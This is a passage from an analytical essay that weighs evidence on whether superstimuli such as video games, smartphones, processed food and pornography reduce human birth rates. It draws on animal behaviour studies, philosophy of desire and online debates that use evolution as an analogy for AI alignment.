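Games may instead fill time that poor job prospects have already left free. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showed in 2019 that where competition from Chinese imports destroyed American factory jobs, marriages and births also fell. Games aren't needed to explain those declines. Employment among American men in their late twenties and early thirties also recovered much of its earlier decline in the late 2010s, while games kept improving, which is hard to explain if games were the main reason men had left work. Probably both effects operate, since a man who loses his job plays because he has the time,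 and a good game may make him slower to look for another job.

### Games and casual sex

In *Why Are Fewer Young Adults Having Casual Sex?* (2021), the sociologists Scott South and Lei Lei asked similar questions about the decline in young adults' sexual activity. They used survey interviews with unpartnered Americans aged 18 to 23, conducted in several waves between 2007 and 2017. The share who had recently had casual sex fell from 38 to 24 per cent among men and from 31 to 22 per cent among women.

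South and Lei calculated how much smaller the fall would have been if other habits had not changed. For men, more computer gaming accounted for about a quarter of the fall, or between 3 and 4 of the 14 percentage points. Less drinking accounted for somewhat more, and living with parents for a smaller share. For women, less drinking accounted for about a quarter of the fall, and South and Lei detected no contribution from gaming.

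They found no evidence that changes in young people's economic circumstances explained the decline, which counts against the idea that men turned to games because they were poor. But a man who expects to be turned down may stay in and play, and a calculation of this kind would still attribute his lack of casual sex to gaming. Casual sex also accounts for few births, so even a true effect would be weak evidence about how many children these men will have.

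### The iPhone and the birth rate

A phone competes for more hours than any single game, and researchers are now intensively studying its effect on births. Under an exclusive contract, Americans could use an iPhone only on the AT&T network from June 2007 until February 2011, and AT&T's mobile broadband reached only some counties. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Myers and Hooper (2026) used this contract to compare 914 counties where AT&T's mobile broadband covered more than 90 per cent of people with 1,399 where it covered less than 10 per cent.

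Between 2007 and 2011, births to teenagers fell by 26.0 per cent in the covered counties and 13.8 per cent in the others. The covered counties were far more urban, so Myers and Hooper adjusted the comparison in two ways. One method gives more weight to uncovered counties that resemble covered ones in race, urban population and voting, and implies that the iPhone reduced births by 4.5 per cent at ages 15 to 19 and 3.2 per cent at ages 20 to 24. The other gives more weight to counties whose birth rates had moved in parallel with the covered ones before 2007, and implies reductions of 8.0 and 6.6 per cent. Scaled up to the country, these effects and smaller ones at older ages equal 33 to 52 per cent of the fall in the birth rate from 2007 to 2011.

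Dowd (2026), in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, doubts this for three reasons. First, AT&T built its network in richer and more populous areas, and so few counties were comparable that the first method's comparison group amounts to only 77. Second, the Great Recession began in December 2007, and the housing crash hit cities hardest. Third, the early iPhone could do little, with no app store until July 2008 and no Instagram until October 2010, and by 2011 no more than about 13 per cent of Americans in their early twenties owned one.

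Myers and Hooper calculate that if couples formed at random, about 27 per cent of couples in their early twenties in covered areas would have included an iPhone owner in 2011. By their calculation, births among those couples would have had to fall by 14 to 37 per cent to produce the estimated effects.

A check on rival networks helps answer the objection that the recession explains the result. In 2008 and 2009, Verizon and Sprint had strong coverage but no iPhone, and their coverage had no effect on births among women under 25. Once both networks sold Android smartphones, births in their areas began to fall too, as Myers explains in ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026). If the recession alone had produced the AT&T result, coverage by the other networks should probably have shown some effect in 2008. This check is the strongest part of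 the paper, though it can't rule out that AT&T's counties differed in some other way.

The first method did badly on another check. When Myers and Hooper pretended that the iPhone had arrived in 2006, the method still gave an estimated fall of about 4 per cent at ages 20 to 24, larger than its 3.2 per cent estimate for the real launch. They prefer the second method, which passed this test. Neither the size of the effect nor its absence among Black women has a good explanation yet. Dowd suggests testing whether AT&T coverage also predicts home foreclosures. If it does, the recession is the more likely cause.

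### Hills, masts and teenagers

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used rugged terrain as an instrument for 4G coverage. Such terrain makes phone masts and cables expensive, and it should affect teenage births only by limiting people's connections. Across 3,084 American counties, they estimate that an extra 10 percentage points of 4G coverage enlarged the fall in teenage births between 2003 and 2018 by about 9.8 points.

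The instrument predicts coverage well (its F statistic is 82), but hills also make places poorer. When Hudson and Moscoso Boedo include income, the estimate shrinks by about 65 per cent. They leave income out because better coverage may itself raise it, so including it could hide part of the true effect. But if poverty in hilly counties affects births for reasons unrelated to phones, leaving income out exaggerates the effect of phones. Taken literally, the estimate implies that an 80-point gap in coverage would more than halve teenage births, which is nearly the entire national fall over those years. That looks too large for a cause that they say only accelerated an existing decline.

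An article in Reason (2026) objects that births were falling long before smartphones. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo answer that teenage pregnancies fell faster from 2007. Pregnancies at ages 15 to 17 fell by 4.9 per cent a year between 1991 and 2006 and by 9.8 per cent a year between 2007 and 2020. In England and Wales, where contraception is free, conceptions under 18 fell by 1.3 per cent a year before 2007 and by 8.9 per cent a year afterwards.

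Gao, Mullally and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, studied Nigeria, a much poorer country. They matched the birth histories of 80,247 women to the spread of 3G and compared each woman with herself as local coverage improved. A typical increase in coverage (one standard deviation) lowered the yearly chance of a birth at ages 12 to 20 by 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points, or 11 to 16 per cent. Operators tend to build first where the economy is growing, and growth could itself delay births, but later coverage did not predict births before it arrived. They found no effect at ages 20 to 25, and older women had slightly more children.

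### Rewarding phones or absent friends

If phones do reduce births, they may do so by helping young women find work rather than by acting as superstimuli that are more rewarding than people. In Nigeria, young women with phone coverage were more likely to have paid work and moved in with partners later, while their use of contraception did not change.

Myers suspects that phones in the United States fill the hours in which people used to meet, though she concedes that she cannot establish this from her data. A trial gives the idea some support, since people who gave up Facebook for four weeks spent more time with family and friends. But the idea fits national survey results poorly for teenagers, whose births fell most. The share of girls aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month stayed at about a quarter between 2002 and the late 2010s, while the share who used contraception at last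 sex rose from 84 to 94 per cent. The estimated effect on births was also about as large for married women (3.9 per cent) as for unmarried women (4.3 per cent), although a device that stops people meeting should matter most to those without a partner.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo offer a different explanation, in which teenagers want to be wherever their friends are. Let *m* be the share of friends who socialise by phone and *p* the price of a phone. With the values that they use to illustrate their model, a teenager with no particular liking for company in person chooses the phone when

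1.5 + 2*m* − *p* > 1 − *m*

which means when *p* is below 0.5 + 3*m*. If no friends are on their phones, the price has to fall below 0.5 before anyone switches. If all of them are, the phone wins at any price below 3.5. At a price of 1, both arrangements can last, and a group that has moved to phones won't move back if the price rises again to 1. Every member might prefer the old arrangement and still stay on the phone, because nobody is outside to meet. Choosing the phone would then say little about what teenagers most enjoy.

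### Cue, knowledge and children

Games and phones exploit several cues at once, chiefly signs of progress, the chance of reward and attention from others. Nobody has isolated any one of these cues and measured its effect on a person's family life, so "superstimuli" is still a loose description of these products.

Most players stop, knowing that the game is not real and that they have spent the evening on it. Yudkowsky thought that resisting temptation drains a limited supply of mental energy. In 2016, 23 laboratories repeated a standard test of that idea with about 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Yudkowsky also noticed that the players who died must have used a kind of self-control to ignore hunger and tiredness for so long. Their deaths fit the proxy reading, since hunger and tiredness did not make them stop. The reader who never bought World of Warcraft fits the local-exploitation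 reading, because he saw the danger and avoided the game.

If 3 per cent of people have gaming disorder, and none of them ever had a child, births would be about 3 per cent lower, provided that their would-be partners found someone else. That is a rough upper limit on how much games reduce births, and the real effect must be much smaller because many heavy players are teenagers who will stop. Phones could reduce births more because nearly everyone has one, but some of those births may only be delayed. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo calculate that American women born in 1990 had an average of 1.62 children by the age of 33 and would have about 0.38 more at 2023 rates, for a total of 2.0, compared with 2.16 for women born in 1975.

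## What the cases show about what people want

LessWrong's reference page *Superstimuli* describes superstimuli as meeting people's desires better than anything their ancestors came across. This description assumes that people want superstimuli, which the cases have to show. A gull chick's pecking at a red rod doesn't show whether the chick wants anything. The argument that people pursue proxies rather than fitness needs evidence that they want a cue as well as respond to it, because a response can have other causes.

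### Three explanations of one response

An animal that responds to a dummy as strongly as to the real thing may want the real thing and mistake the dummy for it. It may instead want the cue itself, and would then choose a redder bill or a bigger egg even if it knew which was real. Or the response may be a reflex that involves no want, like a knee jerk.

Lorenz and Tinbergen reported in 1938 that a greylag goose retrieves a stray egg by hooking it with her bill and drawing it back to the nest. If someone takes the egg away halfway, she often keeps drawing her bill towards her chest, but the small sideways movements that keep an egg from rolling off stop at once. She presumably doesn't think the egg is still there or want to pull at nothing. The sideways movements depend on feeling the egg, while the pull, once started, can finish without it.

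| Explanation | After the animal learns what the object is | When something blocks the usual way of getting it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The response stops | It tries other ways until it learns |
| Wants the cue | The response continues | It tries other ways |
| Reflex | The response continues | It repeats the same movement or stops |

The table is only a rough guide, because a slow learner keeps making a mistake for a long time, and a want can fade for other reasons, as when a chick loses interest in a bill it has seen too often.

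### What the frog snaps at

A frog flicks its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving, including a pellet rolled past it. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the frog has made a mistake, because the answer depends on what its visual system represents. If it represents flies, the frog mistook the pellet for a fly, but if it represents small dark moving things, the frog saw correctly and swallowed something useless. Nearly every small dark moving thing in a pond was an insect, so selection would have favoured the same nerve cells whichever of these they represented. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same difficulty with neurons that respond to small targets, which might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot.

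The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out several answers, including Fred Dretske's. His example was a marine bacterium that needs to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it guide it down to the oxygen-free mud on the sea floor, and a person with a bar magnet can lead it up to its death. Dretske hoped to count this as a mistake made by nature, but he couldn't, because the magnets still detect magnetic north perfectly even when they fail to detect safe mud. He concluded at the time that a creature represents one definite thing only if it can learn new ways of detecting that thing, which the bacterium cannot.

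Ruth Millikan instead considers what had to be present for the response to help the animal. Snapping fed ancestral frogs only when there was food in front of them, so she holds that the frog's visual state means "frog food" and that a frog snapping at a pellet is mistaken.

Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to challenge Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. These kimu enjoy red so much that they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the climbers' brains represent a place without snorf. Pietroski thinks they climb only because they like red, since a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would happily join a crowd of snorf to look at a red flag.

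Millikan accepts the odd result. Price (2001) defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red flowers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that seeing a sunrise is reason enough to climb, and that Price's account leaves the walk towards the flag without a rational explanation. This reply seems right. The proxy reading treats people like the kimu, who have a liking that selection kept for another reason.

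On David Papineau's theory, by contrast, a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it. A couple who want sex and take the pill would then seem to want a baby without knowing it. The encyclopedia's objection is that a person might want sex and neither babies nor bonding, even if those are what mattered for fitness. Papineau's theory does not describe what people mean by "want" when they ask whether a man wants children.

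Experiments can narrow the question for some animals. In 1960 Jane Brower and colleagues gave toads live bumblebees, which stung them. The toads soon refused both bumblebees and the robber flies that look like them. Snapping that stops after a bad result is not a fixed reflex. Similarly, mice switched from a sweetener to glucose once their guts had responded to the sugar.

Nobody has done a comparable experiment on the male beetles that mounted beer bottles. A male staying on a bottle while ants bite him doesn't show that he is acting on reflex, because he might stay just as long on a female. A researcher could let males mate with females first, and then put a female and a bottle side by side. A male that had mistaken the bottle for a female might now go to the female, guided by her smell or feel. If he went back to the bottle every time, he would seem to like large, brown, shiny things for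 their own sake.

### A test for creatures that can read the label

The test is much easier to run on people because they can be told what an object is. Someone who drinks an artificially sweetened cola thinking it contains sugar should lose interest on learning the truth if they wanted sugar, but keep drinking it if they wanted sweetness.

What a case shows depends on whether the person learns where a desire came from or learns something about its object, such as that a picture is not a partner. In Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander writes that he knows why evolution gave him a sex drive, and that knowing this has not made him want to reproduce instead. If he wanted sex only as a means to fitness, learning that protected sex does nothing for fitness would change what he wanted, just as people stop taking a medicine when they learn that it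 doesn't work. His drive persists, so he probably doesn't want sex for the sake of fitness. That does not show whether he would prefer a picture to a partner.

A response can also persist despite what a person knows and still not be a preference. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equally long lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Emotional responses can persist in the same way. In 1986 Paul Rozin and colleagues asked people to rate two pieces of the same chocolate fudge, one a plain disc and one moulded to look like dog faeces. The participants knew that both were fudge and still found the moulded piece much less appealing.

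If a false cue can repel people who know it is false, it can presumably attract them too. A craving or thrill that persists is therefore weak evidence of what somebody wants. Actions are better evidence, especially when people know the facts, have time to think and must make an effort. A carpenter who sees two equal lines as unequal will still measure and cut two equal shelves.

### Food, sweetener, pornography and games

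The evidence from food is mixed. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen reported an experiment in which about 200 employees in Amsterdam chose a snack for the following week. When the day came, the researchers let them choose again, and many who had picked something healthy switched to something like chocolate or crisps, though they had learned nothing new about chocolate. Their choice a week ahead is the better guide to what they wanted on reflection, and the switch shows how much a snack within reach can change what people choose.

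Giving people more information does little by itself. In 2025 Cochrane, a medical evidence network, estimated that calorie labels reduce the energy in the food people select by about 1.8 per cent, or 11 kilocalories in a 600-kilocalorie meal. Most eaters already knew roughly what they were eating, so labels had no large mistake to correct. People more often misjudge how much they have eaten, because soft, dense food is slow to fill them up, a problem that GLP-1 drugs reduce. The taste for such food therefore looks like a real preference, while much of the overeating looks like a failure of the body to register how much it has eaten.

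Sucralose is the clearest case of people wanting a cue, since buyers know it contains no sugar. It is less clear how long people would keep liking sweetness if it never came with energy. One reader of Yudkowsky's work reported chewing M&Ms and spitting them out for fifteen minutes a day. After three days the reader had little liking for chocolate, and it gradually returned only after more than a year. That would fit the mouse experiments, although another reader replied that spitting out food might put anyone off it.

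Arousal from pornography resembles the illusion because it happens without a decision and persists even when the viewer knows that nobody is there. But searching for films, paying for them and setting time aside are deliberate, so many viewers do want the images. They may still want a partner more, and knowing that a film is only a film doesn't show which they would choose. Brain scans by Voon and colleagues also suggest that how much people want explicit material can differ from how much they like it.

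The test reveals little about games. Players know that the monsters are imaginary, but they are not playing for the monsters. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Kaj Sotala suggests that people play computer games for reasons that also motivated hunter-gatherers, such as passing the time, enjoying a story, socialising or feeling competent. Games can actually provide all of these. A player who loses a job over a game has neglected other things he wants, but he has not necessarily mistaken the game for something it isn't.

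### Descendants on offer

Yudkowsky argues that people are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximisers. This is his answer to the possible objection that people want food, sex and status as a route to descendants, even if they rarely think about it. *Adaptation executors* quotes Tooby and Cosmides's reason, which is that natural selection cannot "see" an individual in a particular situation and tailor their behaviour to it. Selection can only favour dispositions that worked on average in the past.

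Some readers objected that this confuses two levels of explanation, since a chess program only executes instructions and people still say it is trying to win. But a chess program chooses moves by calculating how good each position is, and no part of a person's appetite calculates how many descendants they will have. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* notes that most animals could not want fitness at all, because they do not know what it is.

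In Soares's 2022 thought experiment, readers knowingly choose whether to swap all their enjoyment of beautiful sights for a more efficient survival mechanism. Almost everyone would refuse. But the swap requires a stranger to alter their brains, and they may refuse for that reason rather than to keep enjoying scenery, so real offers are more informative.

Ben Pace, in a comment on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, described what a woman who cared only about fitness could do today. She could have her eggs removed and stored, then pay or persuade other women to carry them. Pace guessed that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way, and a few could have tens of thousands. Men can do something similar far more cheaply by donating sperm, but very few donate as much as they can. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a man who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating, a case so unusual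 that it made headlines around the world.

Shoshannah Tekofsky disagreed with Pace. She knows people, most of them women, who base all their major decisions on how many children they will have and how well those children will do. She added that society would condemn a woman who followed Pace's plan, and might shun her children too, so even someone devoted to fitness might hold back. Rob Bensinger then asked whether such parents would consider raising many poor children with few options if doing so led to more grandchildren. Someone who cared only about fitness would consider this without revulsion. Most parents would presumably be appalled, which suggests they care how their children's lives go, not only how many descendants they have.

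Quintin Pope argued that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness. James Payor replied that they did have some sense of the number of their descendants or the power of their family, and that he shares some of those values. Pope agreed that people tend to value these older notions, but said they differ from fitness. For example, a man who dreams of a large family rarely feels that anonymous sperm donation has given him one. Alexander similarly says that he wants children because he likes them, and that he has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks.

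### Whether fitness was ever the target

Sotala rejects the comparison behind these arguments. In his view, evolution never optimised people for fitness, which measures how strongly selection favours a trait, so nothing went wrong when people turned out not to want it.

Sotala imagines breeding moths for pale wings. He starts with 36 pale moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones, and breeds all the pale moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth passes on a hundred copies of its wing-colour gene, the pale version rises from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that the breeder selected for fitness rather than pale wings, since whatever a breeder picks ends up with the highest fitness by definition. He argues that the same calculation applies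 when hungry birds do the selecting. What the birds select for also changes, as when soot in industrial England favoured dark moths and cleaner air later favoured pale ones again.

On this account, people should still want the particular things that selection favoured, and mostly they do. They want to have sex, have children and look after children, including other people's. Sotala adds that limiting families is not new. He quotes an anthropology book reporting that foragers kept few children, partly because a mother on the move could carry only one. During fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. He concludes that people have always weighed children against other concerns, so modern couples who have few are using an old system of priorities. He also cites a 2022 study in which 78 per cent of people had or wanted children.

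A commenter called leogao accepted most of these facts but rejected the conclusion. Nature does not pick a wing colour at random, as a breeder can. Dark moths spread through sooty cities because they survived and reproduced better there, so survival and reproduction are closer to being the target than any one colour is. Leogao argued that people have the same drives as before, but that those drives lead to fewer children in a modern environment.

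Sotala answered by separating two versions of the argument. He agrees with the weaker one, that a drive goes on doing what it does when circumstances change, whatever it was originally good for. He sees no evidence for the stronger one, that human behaviour has become completely divorced from what selection favoured. In a later reply, leogao argued that abstract drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death can produce behaviour that no ancestor showed, like eradicating smallpox. Sotala thought that early humans would still have understood why anyone wanted to eradicate the disease.

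They disagree less than it first appears. Both hold that people want many particular things, not fitness itself. Parental love is itself a proxy, so Sotala's account is a version of the proxy reading in which the proxies still work fairly well. It counts against the idea that people would follow any one cue wherever it led.

### Resisting one want for the sake of another

People who diet, give up pornography or delete a game usually do it for the sake of other proxies, such as health or a partner. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, borrows the term "vicarious selectors" for internal sensations that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. A dieter who refuses cake for the sake of health is choosing one such stand-in over another.

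The aims that win are often broader, in that one cue is not enough to satisfy them. A drop of sucralose satisfies a taste for sweetness, but the wish to see one's children grow up takes years of events to satisfy. Alexander calls the wish for children perhaps "a little more robust" than the sex drive, and not fundamentally different from it. That difference is enough to support the local-exploitation reading, because wants that are harder to fool can keep the others in check.

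Broader proxies can also fail. Yudkowsky's example is a video in which make-up, careful photography and retouching turn an ordinary woman into a billboard model more beautiful than any real one. A woman who diets to look like that model resists the candy bar because of another superstimulus. If she loses too much weight, she may stop ovulating, which would harm her fertility more than the candy bar would have.

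Yudkowsky also doubted that people could resist superstimuli for long. In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, he argued that humans evolved only a limited ability to resist temptation through abstract thought, since ancestors with too much willpower probably starved themselves to please the gods. He suspected that superstimuli use up the mental energy needed for resistance faster than ancestral temptations did.

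The large 2016 replication counted against the idea that people have a limited supply of willpower, but some psychologists objected that its task had not been demanding enough. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs, whose earlier research had supported the idea, and her colleagues reported a new test in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 people. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations. At that size, a person who had just exercised self-control would do worse than a rested person about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. These were short laboratory tasks, so they don't show that resisting for years is easy. Dieters do regain weight, but rising appetite explains much of that without assuming a limited supply of willpower.

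Alexander instead describes a planning part of the mind that competes with older instincts. Which side wins depends partly on fixed rules and partly on which has brought more reward in the past. No resource runs out in this account, and the planner can win by acting early. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, writing that people who find candy bars too tempting can choose to work where there are no vending machines. He added that economists' models usually imply that such options are enough unless people underestimate how weak they will be.

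Supermarkets put sweets beside the till, where shoppers can't avoid them. Several British chains have removed them or cut them back. In 2018 Katrine Ejlerskov and colleagues estimated that purchases of small packets of sweets, chocolate and crisps fell by about 17 per cent immediately after these changes. The same sweets were still a few aisles away, but many shoppers evidently didn't bother to get them. So some of the earlier buying was closer to a reflex than to a settled want.

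### A species with culture

The philosophers who questioned whether overeating is a good example of supernormal stimulation also doubt the framework behind the concept. Early ethologists tied the concept closely to innate releasing mechanisms, sign stimuli and fixed action patterns. Later ethologists have largely abandoned those ideas, but writers on human superstimuli have mostly kept them. The philosophers also argue that exploiting a bias works differently in a species with culture, which limits how much the animal cases can show about people.

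Lorenz had already noticed part of the problem when he granted that some signals, such as the colours of national flags, might work through learned perception. A patriot may respond to a flag as strongly as a stickleback does to a red belly, but nobody inherits a response to a particular flag.

Culture can also reverse an inherited response. Chillies contain a chemical that causes a burning pain, and most mammals avoid them. In 1980 Rozin and Deborah Schiller described a Mexican village where children learned to like chilli as they grew up, while the local dogs and pigs, which regularly ate spicy scraps, did not. A theory of exaggerated attractions would not have predicted that people would come to want a cue that evolved to put mammals off.

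A strong human response to a product may come from an inherited bias, from learning or from both, and the strength of the response does not show which. Newborns suck harder for sweet water than for plain water, so people inherit a liking for sweetness. Nobody has comparable evidence of an inherited liking for video game scores or phone alerts.

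## Whether the cost reaches survival and reproduction

A person can want sweetness or sexual novelty for its own sake and still have as many children as they would have had otherwise. Supporting the strong form of the proxy reading therefore requires evidence that the products leave people with fewer descendants. The table below compares the cases. For animals, the information column describes what they did after a chance to learn.

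| Case | Cue | Way it failed | Response when informed | Measured cost in health | Measured cost in offspring | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulls: model bills and giant eggs | Redness and thinness; size | Exaggeration | Chicks lose interest; eggs untested | None measured | None measured | Strong on the cue, none on cost |
| Beetles on bottles | Brown, shiny, dimpled surface | Imitation | Untested | One male found dead | Not measured | Weak |
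| Mayflies on asphalt | Horizontally polarised light | Imitation, sometimes exaggeration | No chance to learn | None measured | Every egg laid there | Strong for the female, weak for the population |
| Warblers with a cuckoo | Rapid begging calls | Imitation | No sign of learning | None measured | The whole brood | Strong |
| Pets | Infant features | Imitation | Owners know | None measured | None found; births rose after people got a dog | Moderate |
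| Processed food | Energy density, softness, fat with carbohydrate | Exaggeration, separation | Extra appetite persists; many people diet | About 500 extra kilocalories a day; obesity shortens life | Obese Americans often have fewer children; cause unclear | Strong on eating, weak on offspring |
| Sucralose | Sweetness | Separation | Buyers choose it knowingly | No clear harm | Not measured | Strong in mice, thin in people |
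| Pornography | Naked bodies, novelty | Imitation, exaggeration | Arousal persists | A small minority lose control | Not measured | Weak |
| Video games | Progress, chance rewards, company | Exaggeration, separation | Most players stop | Disorder in about 2 to 3 per cent | Not measured | Weak |
| Phones | Attention from others | Imitation, exaggeration | Use persists | Disputed | 3 to 8 per cent fewer births under 25, perhaps delayed | Moderate, disputed |

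The clearest losses of offspring are in mayflies and warblers, which cannot recognize what they are responding to. In people, researchers have measured harm to health far better than harm to family size, partly because a biologist can count a warbler's brood within weeks, while a woman's family may take twenty-five years to complete. The lack of measurements therefore doesn't mean that the cost to human reproduction is zero.

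### Most people still raise children

Defenders of the local-exploitation reading can point out that most people feed themselves adequately, find partners and have children even though these products are widespread. Ultra-processed food supplies more than half the calories in Britain and the United States, most young men have watched pornography, and nearly every adult has a phone. The Pew Research Center reported that 86 per cent of American women aged 40 to 44 were mothers in 2016, up from 80 per cent in 2006. But these women were already in their thirties when the iPhone appeared, so the figure is weak evidence about people who grew up with smartphones.

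In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight took seven goals that helped our ancestors reproduce, drawn from a 2010 psychology paper, and scored how strongly people still pursue each one out of ten. Food and other bodily needs got 9.5, status 10, finding a mate 8 and parenting 7, and the average across all seven was 8.2. He admits that he made the numbers up, but most people would probably agree that these goals still matter a great deal.

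The average is misleading because the goals do not contribute equally to fitness. Someone who eats well, stays safe and wins respect but has no interest in children would score highly and might leave no descendants, much like a healthy mayfly that lays its eggs on a road. The parenting score matters most, and only friendship scored lower.

One of dynomight's readers suggested that people accept substitutes for minor pleasures but not for important ones. Most people would happily eat calorie-free M&Ms, but the idea of raising an artificial child horrifies them. If that is right, people resist substitutes for the steps that reproduction depends on. But the reader also listed AI friends among the horrifying substitutes, and many people have already tried one.

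### Does a large population settle it?

Cannell's argument in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* concerns the whole species and counts only extinction as failure. He says humans are an enormous success by any reasonable count of gene copies. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders died out, and they have found none.

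By that standard, no superstimulus has come close to defeating evolution's design. But the standard is very lenient, since a product that halved the number of children in every family for a century would not count as a defeat. The missing ruins are also weak evidence because, as one reply to the essay suggested, intelligent species may often fail this way but be rare to begin with.

A commenter used a hypothetical gene to explain why the number of humans is the wrong measure. The gene slightly lowers the fertility of the whole species but leaves its carriers slightly more fertile than non-carriers. It spreads until everyone has it, even if the species then dies out. Population size therefore doesn't show whether a species' members pursue fitness or whether selection is still acting on them.

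Population also responds slowly to a change in behaviour. Vogl (2026), in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, explains that a population with many young people keeps growing for decades after births per woman fall, because large generations are still having children. In China, births per woman fell below 2.1 more than thirty years ago, but deaths began to outnumber births only in the last few years. Today's population of eight billion is mostly the result of choices that people's parents and grandparents made before smartphones and online pornography existed.

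The birth rate gives an earlier warning. A population replaces itself when women have about 2.1 children on average, because slightly fewer than half of babies are girls and a few girls die before they can become mothers. If 48.8 per cent of babies are girls and 98 per cent of those survive, women who have 1.6 children on average will have 0.488 × 0.98 × 1.6 = 0.77 daughters who survive to childbearing age. Without migration, three generations at that rate would cut the population by more than half. Almost every rich country is now below 2.1, and South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023. These populations have no surplus of offspring like the one that let some mayfly populations survive the loss of many eggs.

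### Births fell before the products existed

Low birth rates are a problem for Cannell's argument, but that doesn't mean superstimuli caused them. In the American birth rates compiled by the economic historian Michael Haines, white women, for whom the record is longest, had an average of 7.04 children in 1800, 3.56 in 1900 and 2.22 in 1940. About nine-tenths of the fall from seven children to today's rate of about 1.6 therefore came before television reached most homes, and before video games or online pornography existed. Guinnane, in *The Historical Fertility Transition*, dates the same change across much of Europe and North America to the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In France it began earlier, in the late eighteenth century.

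Falling child mortality explains only part of the decline in births. If families had fewer births because more of their children survived, fitness need not have fallen. In 1850 about 217 of every 1,000 white American babies died in their first year, compared with 43 in 1940. But the average woman had about 4.2 children who lived to their first birthday in 1850 and only 2.1 in 1940. Vogl reports a rough consensus that falling child mortality reduced births but not the number of surviving children, so other causes must have reduced the number of survivors.

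Later changes in fertility do not follow the spread of the products either. The share of American homes with a television rose from about a tenth in 1950 to nearly nine-tenths in 1960, while births per white woman rose from 2.98 to 3.53. Births per white woman then fell to 1.77 by 1980, before most homes had a games console, and rose to 2.05 by 2000, while games and processed food were spreading.

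A medium can also reduce births without being more enjoyable than children. Vogl cites research on Brazil, where births fell faster in areas that received television programmes showing small families. The viewers may have been copying a way of life they admired rather than choosing television over children.

Engineered superstimuli could still have contributed to recent falls, because a cause that arrives late can speed up a decline already under way.

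### How much of the recent fall can they explain?

The effect of a product on the average birth rate depends on how many people it affects and how much it affects each of them. Suppose births fall from 2.1 to 1.6 per woman, and a tenth of people have 30 per cent fewer children because of some product. (The birth rates are close to the American figures for 2007 and 2024, but the tenth and the 30 per cent are invented.) The product then removes

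0.10 × 0.30 × 2.1 = 0.063

births per woman, which is about an eighth of the fall of 0.5. To explain the whole fall, it would have to cost everyone 24 per cent of their children, or half the population 48 per cent.

Only growth in a product's effect since the fall began can help explain the fall. Processed food was already widespread in 2007, so the relevant change is the rise in American adult obesity from about 34 per cent then to about 40 per cent in the early 2020s. The next table repeats the calculation with the best figures from earlier sections. The rows for games and pornography use extreme assumptions because nobody has measured their effect on family size.

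| Product | Assumption | Births lost per woman | Share of a fall of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed food | Obesity rose by 6 points and makes a woman 14 per cent less likely to become a mother | 0.02 | 4 per cent |
| Video games | Nobody had gaming disorder in 2007; 3 per cent have it now and none of them has children | 0.06 | 13 per cent |
| Pornography | No man watched it in 2007, every man does now, and viewers have 4 per cent fewer children | 0.08 | 17 per cent |
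| Phones | Myers and Hooper's estimate for 2011 is right and the effect has not grown | 0.06 to 0.10 | 13 to 19 per cent |

The highest figures in each row add up to 0.26, about half of the fall. This total counts some people several times, since the same man may play games and watch pornography on the same phone.

If phones have a real effect, the figure for them is the one most likely to be too low. Births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell by 6.2 between 2007 and 2011, when few people owned an iPhone, and Myers and Hooper attribute 2.1 to 3.2 of that fall to the iPhone. They calculated that having an iPhone reduced births among couples in their early twenties by 14 to 37 per cent. If that reduction now applied to every couple of that age, it would account for 30 to 80 per cent of the 47 per cent fall in births to women aged 20 to 24 since 2007.

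That extrapolation has every weakness of the original estimate, which may partly reflect the recession. Dowd adds that scaling the result to the whole country assumes the effect is proportional to network coverage. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the idea that phones matter more once all of one's friends have them.

Phones may delay some births rather than prevent them. According to Marginal Revolution's *New paper on the iPhone and fertility* (2026), the study it discusses cannot separate fewer births from later ones. Since 2007, American birth rates have fallen by 70 per cent at ages 15 to 19 but only 7 per cent at ages 30 to 34, and have risen by 14 per cent at ages 35 to 39. A woman who has two children at 31 instead of 21 still has two, but one who waits too long may have fewer.

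### Contraception or superstimuli?

If a superstimulus is causing births to fall, people should be having less sex or forming fewer couples. Contraception, which is not a superstimulus, would instead reduce pregnancies without reducing how much sex people have.

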